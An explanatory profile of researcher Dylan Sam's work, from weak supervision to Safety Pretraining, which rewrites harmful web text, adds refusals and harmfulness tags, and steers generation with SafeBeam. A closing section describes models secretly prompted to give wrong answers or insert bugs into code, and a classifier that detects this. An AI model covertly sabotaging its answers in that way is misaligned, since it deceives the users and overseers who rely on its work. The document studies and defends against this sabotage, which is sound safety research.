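# Dylan Sam on building safety into language models during pretraining

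## Dylan Sam's career and his early work on learning from imperfect labels

Dylan Sam is a machine learning researcher at OpenAI who works on language model safety. He shares first authorship of *Safety Pretraining* (2025) with Pratyush Maini and Sachin Goyal. The paper argues that developers should deal with harmful material in a model's data at the very start of training, because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once learned. His earlier papers study how to train a model when good labels are scarce and the only substitutes are crude rules or expert knowledge of how the model should behave.

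Sam studied mathematics and computer science at Brown University. His adviser there, Stephen Bach, supervised his honours thesis, *Learning from Dependent Weak Supervision Sources* (2021). Bach also advised Snorkel AI, a company that sells software for learning from cheap labels. Sam then went to Carnegie Mellon University for a PhD in machine learning under Zico Kolter. Along the way he held research posts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the Bosch Center for AI, Amazon, Google Research and Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. In early 2026 he was working at OpenAI while finishing his doctorate. By May 2026, MATS, a programme that pairs research fellows with mentors in AI safety, listed his PhD as complete and his OpenAI post as member of technical staff.

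### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, a formula called the loss measures the model's error as a single number, and the program slightly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For example, if the text reads "the kettle is on the stove" and the model gave "stove" a low probability, the loss at that point is high.

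The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals or harmless answers. A customer can then finetune the assistant on their own data. Even benign finetuning, for instance on school mathematics problems, can unintentionally weaken the safety training.

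Researchers often measure a model's safety by its attack success rate (ASR). They send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a second model judges which replies fulfil the request. The ASR is the share that do, so a model that complies with 12 requests out of 200 has an ASR of 6%. Lower is safer, but the figure depends on the list and the judge, so results from different papers may not be comparable. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so the ASR is more informative alongside a count of over-refusals, the harmless requests that the model turns down.

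### Weak supervision

Sam's first papers on learning are about classifiers, which sort items into categories, and the cost of the labels they learn from. As Sam pointed out in the thesis, hospitals hold many medical records, but paying doctors to categorise them is expensive. Weak supervision replaces handmade labels with labels from cheap rules that are often wrong.

Suppose someone wants a spam filter but has no labelled messages, so they write three rules. The first votes "spam" if a message contains the word "free", the second votes "spam" if it contains a link, and the third votes "not spam" if it greets the recipient by name. A rule abstains when its condition isn't met. For the message "Dear Maria, your free ticket for the staff concert is at this link," the vote is two to one for spam, even though the message is legitimate.

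The simplest procedure accepts that and records "spam" as the training label (a *pseudolabel*) or, more softly, "two-thirds spam". A better one weights the votes. If a small hand-checked sample shows that the "free" and link rules are each right 60% of the time and the greeting rule 95%, a standard formula gives each vote the weight ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the rule's error rate. The two spam votes then weigh 0.41 each and the greeting vote 2.94, so the label becomes "not spam". One then trains an ordinary classifier on a large stock of messages labelled this way, and it can use words that no rule mentions.

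That weighting is optimal only if the rules make their mistakes independently. Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees*, argued that there is no reason to expect this. In their example, two rules are used to find firetrucks in pictures of vehicles, one by detecting trucks and the other by detecting wheels. Both mislabel a delivery truck, so a method that treats their votes as independent gives them too much weight. The researchers also proved that if only the rules' error rates are known, no way of combining the votes can be guaranteed to beat the single best rule.

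It helps to know how often the rules disagree, which can be measured without labels. If three rules are each wrong 20% of the time and every pair disagrees on 10% of items, the majority vote could be wrong as often as 25% of the time, which is worse than using one rule alone. At 30% disagreement, the worst case falls to 15%. At 40% it is zero, because no two rules err on the same item. In general, for three rules with equal error ε and equal disagreement *d*, the majority vote is sure to do at least as well as a single rule only when *d* is at least 4ε/3. For larger sets, the method uses a linear program, a standard way of maximising a quantity under linear constraints, to find the worst pattern of overlapping errors that fits the measurements. It then picks a subset of rules whose worst case is low.

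Mazzetto and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks, each a choice between two kinds of animal. The labellers detected attributes such as stripes or flippers, which they had learned from pictures of other animals. On the 20% of tasks with the weakest labellers, the best variant reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a standard method that assumes independence and 55.9% for a plain majority vote. On the 20% with the strongest labellers, the standard method was slightly ahead, 99.0% to 98.8%, so the improvement comes when the labellers are weak. The guarantee also depends on decent estimates of the labellers' error rates. With very few labelled examples, these estimates can contradict the observed disagreements. The program then has no solution for that set of labellers, and the algorithm skips it.

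A companion paper by Mazzetto, Cousins, Sam, Bach and Upfal, *Adversarial Multi Class Learning under Weak Supervision with Performance Guarantees* (2021), extended the approach from two categories to many. At each step of training, a linear program finds the labelling on which the current classifier performs worst, among those consistent with what is known about the rules' accuracy. The classifier then improves against that labelling. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, cites this work.

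At Carnegie Mellon, Sam and Kolter (2022), in *Losses over Labels*, asked why the votes should become a label at all. A pseudolabel keeps the rules' verdict and discards their grounds. Whoever wrote the first spam rule knew that it looks at the word "free", yet a classifier that gets only "two-thirds spam" has to find that out again from the data. Their method, published at the AAAI conference in 2023, turns each rule λᵢ into a loss of its own and looks for the classifier *h* that minimises the average over the rules that vote:

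$$\hat h=\arg\min_h \sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m(x_j)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_i^*(x_j,h)$$

$$\ell_i^*(x,h)=\mathbb{1}\{\lambda_i(x)\neq\emptyset\}\left(\ell\big(h(x),\lambda_i(x)\big)+\alpha\left\|\big[c\,\nabla\tilde\lambda_i-\nabla\tilde h\big]^{+}\right\|_2^2\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of unlabelled examples, *m* is the number of rules, and *m*(*x*) is the number of rules that vote on example *x*. The indicator at the front removes any rule that abstains (∅). The term ℓ is an ordinary penalty for contradicting a rule's vote. The paper proves that averaging such penalties amounts to training on the soft majority label, so ℓ by itself adds nothing new.

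The addition is the gradient term. A gradient here measures how strongly the output of the classifier or the rule responds to each word. Strictly, a yes-or-no rule has no gradient, so Sam and Kolter smooth it by averaging its output over inputs with words randomly switched on and off. The brackets with the plus sign keep only shortfalls, so the classifier is penalized only if it responds to "free" less than *c* times as much as the rule does. The number α sets how heavily this penalty counts.

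On five text datasets from a standard benchmark, the method came first on three. The margins were small (83.4% against 82.7% for the runner-up on news topics), and on Yelp reviews it trailed the best rival by about five points. Removing the gradient term lowered scores by between 0.5 and 1.1 points on four datasets and raised them slightly on the fifth. The method did better against its rivals with only 100 unlabelled examples, leading on all five datasets, and by 63.2% to 54.7% on news topics. That fits the reasoning behind it, because a model with little data has less chance to rediscover what the rule's author already knew. One drawback is that α and *c* need tuning, which may require more labelled data for validation.

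Large language models are now an alternative to handwritten rules for labelling data. Lang (2025), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, describes them as effective "synthetic annotators" that need few examples or none. Their labels are imperfect too, so the question of how to learn from an unreliable labeller still matters.

### Domain knowledge as a constraint

A rule about which words should matter is one case of something broader, a statement made in advance about how a model should arrive at its answers. A classifier for skin cancer, for example, should take no notice of stray patches in the photographs. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, put such statements into a general form. Rattana Pukdee and Sam contributed equally to the paper, which measures violations with a function φ that is zero when a model *h* behaves as required on an input and positive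 otherwise. Training then becomes

$$\min_{h}\ \hat L(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\phi(h,x'_1)+\dots+\phi(h,x'_k)}{k}\le\tau$$

where L̂(*h*) is the model's average loss on the *n* labelled examples. In words: fit those examples as well as possible, while keeping the average violation on *k* further examples below a tolerance τ. Those further examples need no labels, because one can check whether a model looks at the background of a picture without knowing what the picture shows.

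The constraint should reduce the number of labels needed because it rules out some of the models under consideration. The usual guarantee on a model's error on new data includes a term called the Rademacher complexity, which roughly measures how well the class of models could fit random labels. Ruling out models shrinks this term, and the paper quantifies the reduction for linear models on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the constraint keeps the model's weights within an angle τ of a known reference, then in high dimensions the bound on the term is multiplied by about sin τ. An angle of 30 degrees halves the bound, and since the bound also falls with the square root of the number of labels, a quarter of the labels would then give the same bound as without the constraint.

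If the advance knowledge is wrong, too tight a tolerance can exclude every good model, and no amount of data makes up for that. The constrained problem is hard to solve when the model is a neural network, so Pukdee and colleagues alternate between training on the labelled data and pulling the model back towards models that satisfy the constraint. They found this more accurate than simpler penalty methods.

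Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, put the same kind of knowledge in a different place. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over many possible settings of the weights, where an ordinary network keeps only one setting. The *prior* is that distribution before the network has learned from any labelled data, and the labels then turn it into the *posterior*, from which predictions come. The usual prior draws each weight independently from a bell curve around zero. It is convenient for computation and says nothing about the task. The paper starts from this prior, *p*(*w*), and reweights it by how well each setting *w* respects the domain knowledge on unlabelled examples X′:

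$$p(w\mid X',\phi)\ \propto\ \prod_{x'_i\in X'}\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(h_w,x'_i);\,0,\tau^2\big)\cdot p(w)$$

𝒩 is again the bell curve, now centred on zero violation. A setting with a violation of τ on one example keeps about 61% of the weight it would have had with no violation, and a setting with a violation of 3τ keeps about 1%. The resulting distribution is too hard to compute exactly, so the method fits a simpler distribution to it and uses that as the prior.

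One test used DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a patch in the background. The patch is paired with certain digits in the training pictures and different ones in the test pictures, so a network that relies on it will fail. The domain knowledge was "ignore the background", and φ measured how strongly the output responded to background pixels. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 76.41% with the usual prior to 78.21% with the prior that used this knowledge, and the violation fell from 1.06 to 0.44. In a second task, predicting the motion of a double pendulum, the prior cut violations of energy conservation by more than 90%, but the prediction error rose slightly. Sam and colleagues attributed the higher error to the 18,000 labelled examples, which were enough to learn from without the prior.

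### Choosing pretraining data

In early 2025, Sam published *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025), which came from an internship at Google Research. It concerns general ability rather than safety. People who assemble pretraining sets often need to know how similar two texts are, either to find more text like a trusted source or to remove repetition. They typically convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and measure the distance between lists. But most models that produce embeddings are general-purpose or made for tasks such as search, so Sam and his colleagues asked whether they suit selecting pretraining data.

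One test that needed little compute was to group texts by embedding and check whether a language model had similar loss on texts in the same group. Embeddings from a small language model trained on the same data did far better on this test than those from any off-the-shelf model. Gecko, a recent embedding model for search, did no better than older ones.

In a more compute-intensive test, the team used each embedding to sort the Pile, a large public text collection, into roughly 170 million groups of about five passages. They kept the most central passage of each group and pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the resulting 200 billion tokens. They averaged each embedding's scores over 23 tasks and three training runs.

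| How the text was selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 51.92 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 52.85 |
| BERT | 53.07 |
| Small language model, average of token embeddings | 53.13 |
| Gecko | 53.30 |
| Small language model, final layer | 53.83 |

Every embedding beat random selection, and the one from the small model's final layer did best. Surprisingly, the token average came close to Gecko even though it ignores word order. The differences are small, however, and uneven across tasks. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, Gecko's selection raised the score from 21.37 to 40.12, and that task alone accounts for more than half of Gecko's average gain over random selection. Gecko came second here but did poorly on the loss test, so that test, which takes less compute, is at best a rough guide to these results. Sam and colleagues recommend the token average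 for anyone short of computing power, since it takes little more than looking up each token in a table.

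## How Safety Pretraining rewrites harmful training text, and what it achieved

A few months after the study of data selection, Sam returned to pretraining data, this time to make models safer. Maini and colleagues released *Safety Pretraining* in April 2025. The version they published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, adds Matt Fredrikson as a tenth author and keeps the same headline results.

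Safety Pretraining starts from the premise that "alignment is not unlearning". On this view, post-training teaches a model to hold back knowledge and habits it picked up in pretraining, but they stay in the weights, where a clever prompt or a little further training can bring them out again. Maini and his co-authors rewrite harmful text before pretraining instead of only removing it, because removing it also removes knowledge. A model that has read nothing about the Holocaust, for example, cannot explain why it was a crime. They compare their method to the way children learn about violence and injustice, in lessons where an adult explains what was wrong, though the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

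### Scoring the text

To find the harmful text in a very large corpus, the team first took a sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each text from 0 to 5 and give a reason. A page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten scores 0, mild swearing 1, medical advice without a disclaimer 2, stereotypes about a social group 3, conspiracy theories 4, and hate speech, violent threats or instructions for illegal acts 5. The scale therefore measures whether a text suits a general audience, which is a much broader question than whether it is dangerous. In a held-out set of 3,001 texts, GPT-4o-mini rated 2,548 at 0, 382 at 1 to 3, and 71 at 4 or 5.

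The team scored the full corpus with two other models. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model that used the same written rubric. The other was a far smaller classifier, built on a text-embedding model and trained on scored examples. Each text kept the higher of its two scores. Sam's early papers also dealt with cheap labellers that disagree, but they weighted the votes. The team used a cruder rule here because it cared far more about keeping harmful text out of the data marked safe than about losing harmless pages from it.

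The classifier alone caught 77% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated 1 or higher, Qwen caught 89%, and the two together caught 95%. A profanity checker, the tool that the makers of the Pile used, caught 3%. The combined scorer also flagged 671 of the 2,548 texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe, about 26%. Because safe texts were much more common than harmful ones, these false alarms made up roughly six in ten of the flagged texts. Other candidates were more erratic. For example, LLaMA 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". All these percentages treat GPT-4o-mini's ratings as correct, so they measure agreement with one model's use of the rubric.

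### Turning harmful pages into lessons and refusals

LLaMA 3.1-8B rephrased the texts that scored 1 to 3. A program picked a style at random for each text, such as a podcast episode, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and child, usually for an audience of middle-school pupils. The model's instructions were to keep all the ideas, explain why any sensitive one is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The team needed several attempts to write the prompt. An early version asked for a high-level summary, and the results left out important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

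One of the original pages was a catalogue entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes the victims' bodies, mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs, and ends with the website's comment form, but it never says that the killings were wrong. In the rewritten version, a child who has seen the postcard asks what is happening in the picture, and the parent explains that these killings were called lynchings and that racism was often behind them. This adds moral context but loses some facts. The part of the dialogue that the paper prints leaves out the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and it describes the victims as hanging from trees, which the original does not mention.

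Texts with scores of 4 or 5 were too harmful for this treatment, so the team had a model turn them into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses. These conversations make up a dataset called RefuseWeb. For example, a page on how to run a phishing scam could become a request for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank passwords. The assistant declines without insulting the user, explains why the request is harmful and, where it can, offers an alternative, such as advice on spotting fraudulent emails. To add variety, the team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations.

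LLaMA 3.1-8B then converted the RefuseWeb conversations into articles like those on educational websites. The phishing exchange might become a short piece on why deceiving people for money is wrong, with headings and no dialogue. This third dataset, Moral Education, was meant to teach the same principles outside a chat format. The full recipe also includes harmfulness tags, which are special tokens inserted into unsafe text so that the model learns to associate these tokens with harm.

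Maini and his co-authors also proposed that anyone releasing a pretraining dataset should publish a Data Safety Report Card with it. The card shows the distribution of safety scores and how often phrases from 14 categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, occur per million tokens. Rephrasing lowered these counts substantially. The scores are probably more informative than the counts, because harmful text and warnings about harm can contain the same phrases. The list for self-harm, for example, includes "suicide hotline", which is likely to appear on pages that offer help.

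### Training and testing the models

To test the data, the team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters using the recipe for SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They trained the standard model on the usual mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and the others on versions of that mixture with altered web text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that reused the set-up, gives the training budget as 600 billion tokens per model.

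All the models then went through essentially the same instruction tuning, and about 10% of that data was safety examples. The standard model therefore had ordinary safety training too, so any remaining difference should come from pretraining. The last stage was benign finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

The team measured the ASR at each stage. A base model may not respond to a request at all, so to test one they rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts for the model to continue. For the later stages, they used four public collections of harmful requests: HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench.

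| Stage | ASR, standard pretraining | ASR, safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| After benign finetuning | 38.8% | 23.0% |

The paper's best-known numbers are lower than those in the table's right-hand column. The body of the paper compares base models at 44% and 11%, and the abstract reports a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. In both comparisons, the safety-pretrained model also uses SafeBeam, which uses the harmfulness tag to steer generation away from harmful continuations. The table shows the effect of the changes to pretraining under ordinary generation, without SafeBeam.

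After instruction tuning, the models look almost equally safe, so testing them only at that point would suggest that pretraining made little difference. A short round of training on the mathematics problems then undoes most of the safety training. This is good evidence for the premise, at least in small models, because it shows that post-training had not removed the standard model's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

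The same holds for the safety-pretrained model, however. Maini and colleagues describe the rise in its ASR after benign finetuning as marginal, but it went from 0.7% to 23.0%. In both cases the ASR ended up a little below that of the base model, though this comparison is rough because the base models were given a different test. The results suggest that safety pretraining makes the ASR after benign finetuning about two-fifths lower than it would otherwise be, but does not prevent the rise. It is also unclear how far this applies to other kinds of finetuning, because only the mathematics problems were tried.

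The figures also depend on the judge model's instructions, which were to ignore vague or very short outputs. A model can therefore score well by refusing a harmful request or by complying badly, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model often answers badly. The paper does not separate these two cases, so an ASR of 23% could exclude many failed attempts to comply.

### What each kind of data contributed

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, the team trained a series of models, adding one kind of data at a time, and measured each model's ASR after benign finetuning. The table below shows these results alongside the models' scores on tests of general ability. The team did not report ability scores for the model trained with refusals but no moral education.

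| Pretraining data | ASR after benign finetuning | Average of nine ability tests | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% |
| Score-0 text only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% |
| + rephrased text | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | – | – | – |
| + moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% |

Training on only score-0 text instead of the raw data tests removal by itself, and it made the model five points less safe. The researchers argue that a model that has never seen unsafe material has not learned how to respond to it. The filter's strictness matters here because the model also lost about a quarter of the harmless web text.

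Adding the rephrased text lowered the ASR by 10.2 points, the largest drop in the series. The improvement over raw data is 5.2 points, but that figure combines the effects of two changes, because this model was trained on rewritten versions of the texts scored 1 to 3 and on nothing from those scored 4 and 5. Training a model on the original wording of all texts scored 3 or below would have isolated the effect of the rewriting.

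Adding refusals lowered the ASR by another 8.5 points. Moral education was added last. The paper's chart shows a final ASR of 23.0%, which matches the main results, but the text says 20.0%. The text also says moral education produced the largest gain, which is wrong on either figure. The gain was 2.1 points according to the chart and 5.1 according to the text, both smaller than the gains from rephrasing and refusals. The paper does not report how much these figures vary between training runs, so a gain of 2.1 points may be chance.

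A harder problem is that the new data differed from the old in more than its moral content. SafeWeb is clean, well-organised prose written by a capable language model, and such text may improve a small model whatever its subject. Sam and colleagues attribute gains in general ability to high-quality synthetic data in their 2026 follow-up. The study lacks a control model trained on the same number of added tokens from harmless pages, rewritten in the same podcast and classroom styles. If that model's ASR fell just as far, the explanations of harm would account for little of the improvement. Without that control, the ablation shows that rewriting works better than deletion, but not which property of the rewritten text is responsible.

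A separate doubt is that RefuseWeb's conversations closely resemble the refusals used in ordinary safety training, so a model pretrained on them has simply had more training in refusing. The paper argues that the effect lasts longer when this training comes early. Testing that would require giving the standard model the same conversations after pretraining and then finetuning it on the mathematics problems. The team ran a similar comparison for the harmfulness tags, but not for the refusals.

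### Costs in ability and helpfulness

The full recipe left the average score on nine tests of general ability almost unchanged, at 42.9% against 42.8% for raw data. However, several of the tests are too hard for models this small to show whether they got worse. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five possible answers to each question, the four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%, about what guessing would give. On MMLU, which has four options, they scored between 27.1% and 28.8%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

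The individual results are mixed. Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, rose from 57.5% to 60.6%. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, fell by about two points. The loss is small, but it goes against the aim of keeping the facts while changing their presentation, and it is consistent with what happened to the Duluth postcard. GSM8K accuracy fell by about a third, from 7.0% to 4.7%. The model with rephrased text alone had reached 7.7%, so the drop came with the refusals and moral education. The recipe may not consistently lower GSM8K scores, though. In 2026, Sam and colleagues pretrained a model with safety data from the start, and it scored 7.4%, compared with 4.9% for a model trained only on safe text. Both models' TriviaQA scores were far lower than those in the 2025 paper, which suggests that the testing conditions differed, so only the direction of the result is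 worth comparing.

Maini and colleagues give two different accounts of over-refusal. In their introduction they concede "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but in their results section they report no such effect. They tested the models on 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful or touch on controversial subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and the safety-pretrained model did at least as well as the standard one.

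A possible explanation comes from the follow-up, in which Sam and colleagues tested their models on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Under ordinary generation, the models trained on safety data early in pretraining complied slightly more often than the others, but with SafeBeam they refused slightly more often. The concession in the 2025 introduction may therefore refer to SafeBeam, in which case the rewritten data did not itself make the model overcautious. The headline 8.4% figure and the favorable result on over-refusal may also come from different ways of running the model.

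### Larger models

All these results come from models with 1.7 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with current assistants. Larger models might gain more from the rewritten text, because they can absorb more of its explanations. They might also gain less, because a capable model can work out harmful things that no single document contains. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues argue that filtering and rewriting documents is not enough for this reason, since a model can combine apparently harmless knowledge into unsafe behaviour. They instead insert short comments on safety at regular intervals throughout the pretraining text, so that the model learns to keep checking whether what it has just read or written is safe.

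## Steering and monitoring a trained model with harmfulness tags and follow-up questions

With the harmfulness tags in *Safety Pretraining*, developers can track the probability that the next token will be the tag as the finished model writes. In a separate project, Sam similarly used the probability of the word "yes" to predict mistakes and detect tampering in models that other people had trained.

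### Harmfulness tags

Maini and colleagues inserted tags at random positions in every passage their scorer had marked unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. A 200-token passage therefore gets about 10 tags, and safe text gets none. The training procedure stays the same because the tag is one more token to predict. Since the positions are random, the model can learn only how likely a tag is, not exactly where it will fall. The best possible prediction is about 5% at each position in unsafe text and zero in safe text. So the tag's probability reflects how harmful the text looks by the scorer's standards, although it should stay low even in very harmful text.

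The idea has a precursor in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence in the training data, based on an automatic scorer's rating. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" token. In models with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by finetuning with the same kind of feedback. Korbak's token is supplied in advance to control what kind of sentence the model writes, whereas the model predicts the harmfulness tag itself, so a program can check the tag's probability at every step.

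### Generating text with SafeBeam

Under ordinary generation in these experiments, a program draws each token at random from the ten likeliest. SafeBeam instead builds on beam search, which develops several partial replies at once and keeps the likeliest. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It extends each partial reply with several likely next tokens, which produces a larger set of candidates.
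2. It runs the model on each candidate to find the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. It keeps the likeliest of the rest and starts again.

At the end, it returns the most likely reply. Sam and colleagues report in their 2026 follow-up that it works with ten partial replies at a time and generates up to 256 tokens.

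Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house. In this simplified example, the search keeps only one partial reply and has four candidates.

| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a crowbar to" | 0.40 | 4.0% |
| "Ask your neighbour for" | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| "I can't help with" | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| "Wait until nobody is" | 0.15 | 3.1% |

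Plain beam search would continue with the crowbar candidate. SafeBeam drops both that candidate and "Wait until nobody is", then continues with "Ask your neighbour for", the more likely of the two that remain.

The rule compares candidates only with each other. If the user had asked for a pancake recipe, all four tag probabilities might lie between 0.01% and 0.04%, and SafeBeam would still drop half the candidates, perhaps including the best one. It would also keep two candidates if all four described ways to force the lock. Generation stops if the model produces the tag itself, which is a partial safeguard in this second case. Sam and colleagues suggest that a developer could then show the user a standard refusal.

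SafeBeam also needs more computation than plain beam search. If each of ten partial replies had ten extensions, the model would have to process 100 candidates at every step instead of ten.

### The fall from 38.8% to 8.4%

Without SafeBeam, the safety-pretrained model's attack success rate after benign finetuning was 23.0%, so roughly half of the headline 30-point drop depends on SafeBeam. Even with SafeBeam, benign finetuning made the model less safe, since the rate had been 0.0% after instruction tuning.

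It is unclear how much of the drop from 23.0% to 8.4% is due to the tags. The 23.0% matches the result for the model trained on rephrased text, refusals and moral education, which suggests that this model had no tags. If so, the drop combines the effects of tagged training data and a different way of generating text. Beam search alone may change the ASR, for example by making a small model's replies more repetitive or vague, and the judge ignores vague replies. Running plain beam search on the same model would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

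The 8.4% figure also depends on generating text with SafeBeam. A company that hosts the model can require it, but someone who downloads the weights can generate text without it.

Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tags need to be in the pretraining data. They compared a model pretrained with the tags to a standard model that saw them only in instruction tuning. After benign finetuning, the ASR was about 8% for the first and about 30% for the second. They conclude that tagging has to start in pretraining, and the 2026 follow-up found that SafeBeam worked best with tags from the beginning. But the 22-point gap probably overstates the benefit of early tagging. The 8% appears to be the result for the full recipe, including the rewritten data, which the standard model lacked, and that data had already lowered the ASR by about 16 points without SafeBeam.

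The team tried tag rates of 3%, 5% and 10%. Attacks succeeded least often at 5%, but the paper doesn't give the success rates, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

### Predicting mistakes with follow-up questions

SafeBeam works only if the developer planned for it before training. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) introduces QueRE (Follow-up Question Representation Elicitation), a method for models that are already trained and that outsiders can reach only by sending queries.

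The method first records the model's answer *a* to a question *x*. It then asks about 50 yes-or-no follow-up questions, each separately, and notes the probability of "yes" each time:

$$z_j=P(\text{yes}\mid x\oplus a\oplus q_j)$$

Here *q*ⱼ is the *j*-th follow-up question, and ⊕ means that one text is placed after another. The probability is shared between "yes" and "no" only, so a value of 0.8 means that "no" has 0.2. A linear classifier then combines the *d* numbers into an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct:

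$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\beta_1z_1+\dots+\beta_dz_d)}}$$

The classifier learns the weights β and the constant *b* from answers already marked right or wrong. For the GPT models, Sam and his co-authors used up to 1,000 such answers per task. They also added a few other features, such as the model's confidence before it had seen its own answer.

The researchers wrote some of the follow-ups by hand, such as "Are you sure?", and had GPT-4o write 40 more. Many of these are unrelated to the answer, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you have a personality?" The classifier uses how the probability of each reply differs between right and wrong answers. If the probability of "yes" to "Would you change your answer?" tends to be 0.6 after wrong answers and 0.3 after right ones, that question gets a negative weight, even though 0.3 is far from a firm "no". Sam and colleagues compare each question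 to a crude labelling rule in weak supervision.

They measured the results by AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GSM8K and on Code Contests, a set of competitive programming problems, the scores were:

| Task | Model | QueRE | Best other method | "Do you think your answer is correct?" alone |
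|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Code Contests | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Code Contests | GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Asking the model directly whether it was right gave almost no information on these tasks, while asking 50 indirect questions gave a fair amount. Still, with a score of 0.79, the classifier misranks about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers. That is accurate enough to decide which answers a person should check first, but not to trust any single answer.

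The results were less consistent elsewhere. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, QueRE scored about 0.95 with three Llama 3 models but only 0.68 with the two GPT models. With the GPT models, it did slightly worse than methods that ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. QueRE often beat classifiers that use a Llama model's internal activations, which outsiders can't see in a closed model. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, QueRE scored 0.95 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.70 for such a classifier. On a hate speech dataset, QueRE scored 0.86 and the classifier scored 0.98.

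One experiment casts doubt on whether QueRE relies on self-knowledge. The team replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, including one about winds in an ancient forest, and still found useful information in the probability of "yes", though the questions usually worked better. The replies therefore seem to be useful partly because they reflect the model's state, and a high score for QueRE is not evidence that the model can judge its own work.

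### When the provider hides the probabilities

When a provider returns only text, one can ask each follow-up *k* times and estimate *z*ⱼ by the share of "yes" replies. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate from 100 replies will typically be off by about 0.05. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so their errors partly cancel out across 50 questions and many training examples.

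The paper proves that with *n* marked answers, the error in the classifier's weights shrinks at the rate

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt n}{k}\right)$$

The first term comes from limited training data and the second from noise in the estimates. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 marked answers halves the first term but doubles the second unless *k*, the number of samples per question, also rises. In a test with GPT-3.5, sampling lowered the AUROC by less than two points. But it takes many queries, since 20 samples for each of 50 questions come to 1,000 queries per answer.

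### Detecting tampering and substituted models

Sam and his co-authors also used the same features to detect hidden instructions in system prompts, the text a developer places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini system prompts with instructions to answer questions incorrectly or insert bugs into code, then used a classifier to distinguish these models from normal ones. On yes-or-no questions, the classifier was right 87% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. On programming problems, it was right 99% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o-mini.

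These figures probably overstate how well the method would catch a real attacker. The appendix lists three harmful and three helpful system prompts for the first task and one harmful prompt for the second. The team tested the classifier on new questions, but the paper doesn't mention testing it on new system prompts. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise those particular prompts, and an attacker would write different ones. The paper takes the results as a sign of robustness to the prompt's wording, but showing that would require a test on unseen prompts.

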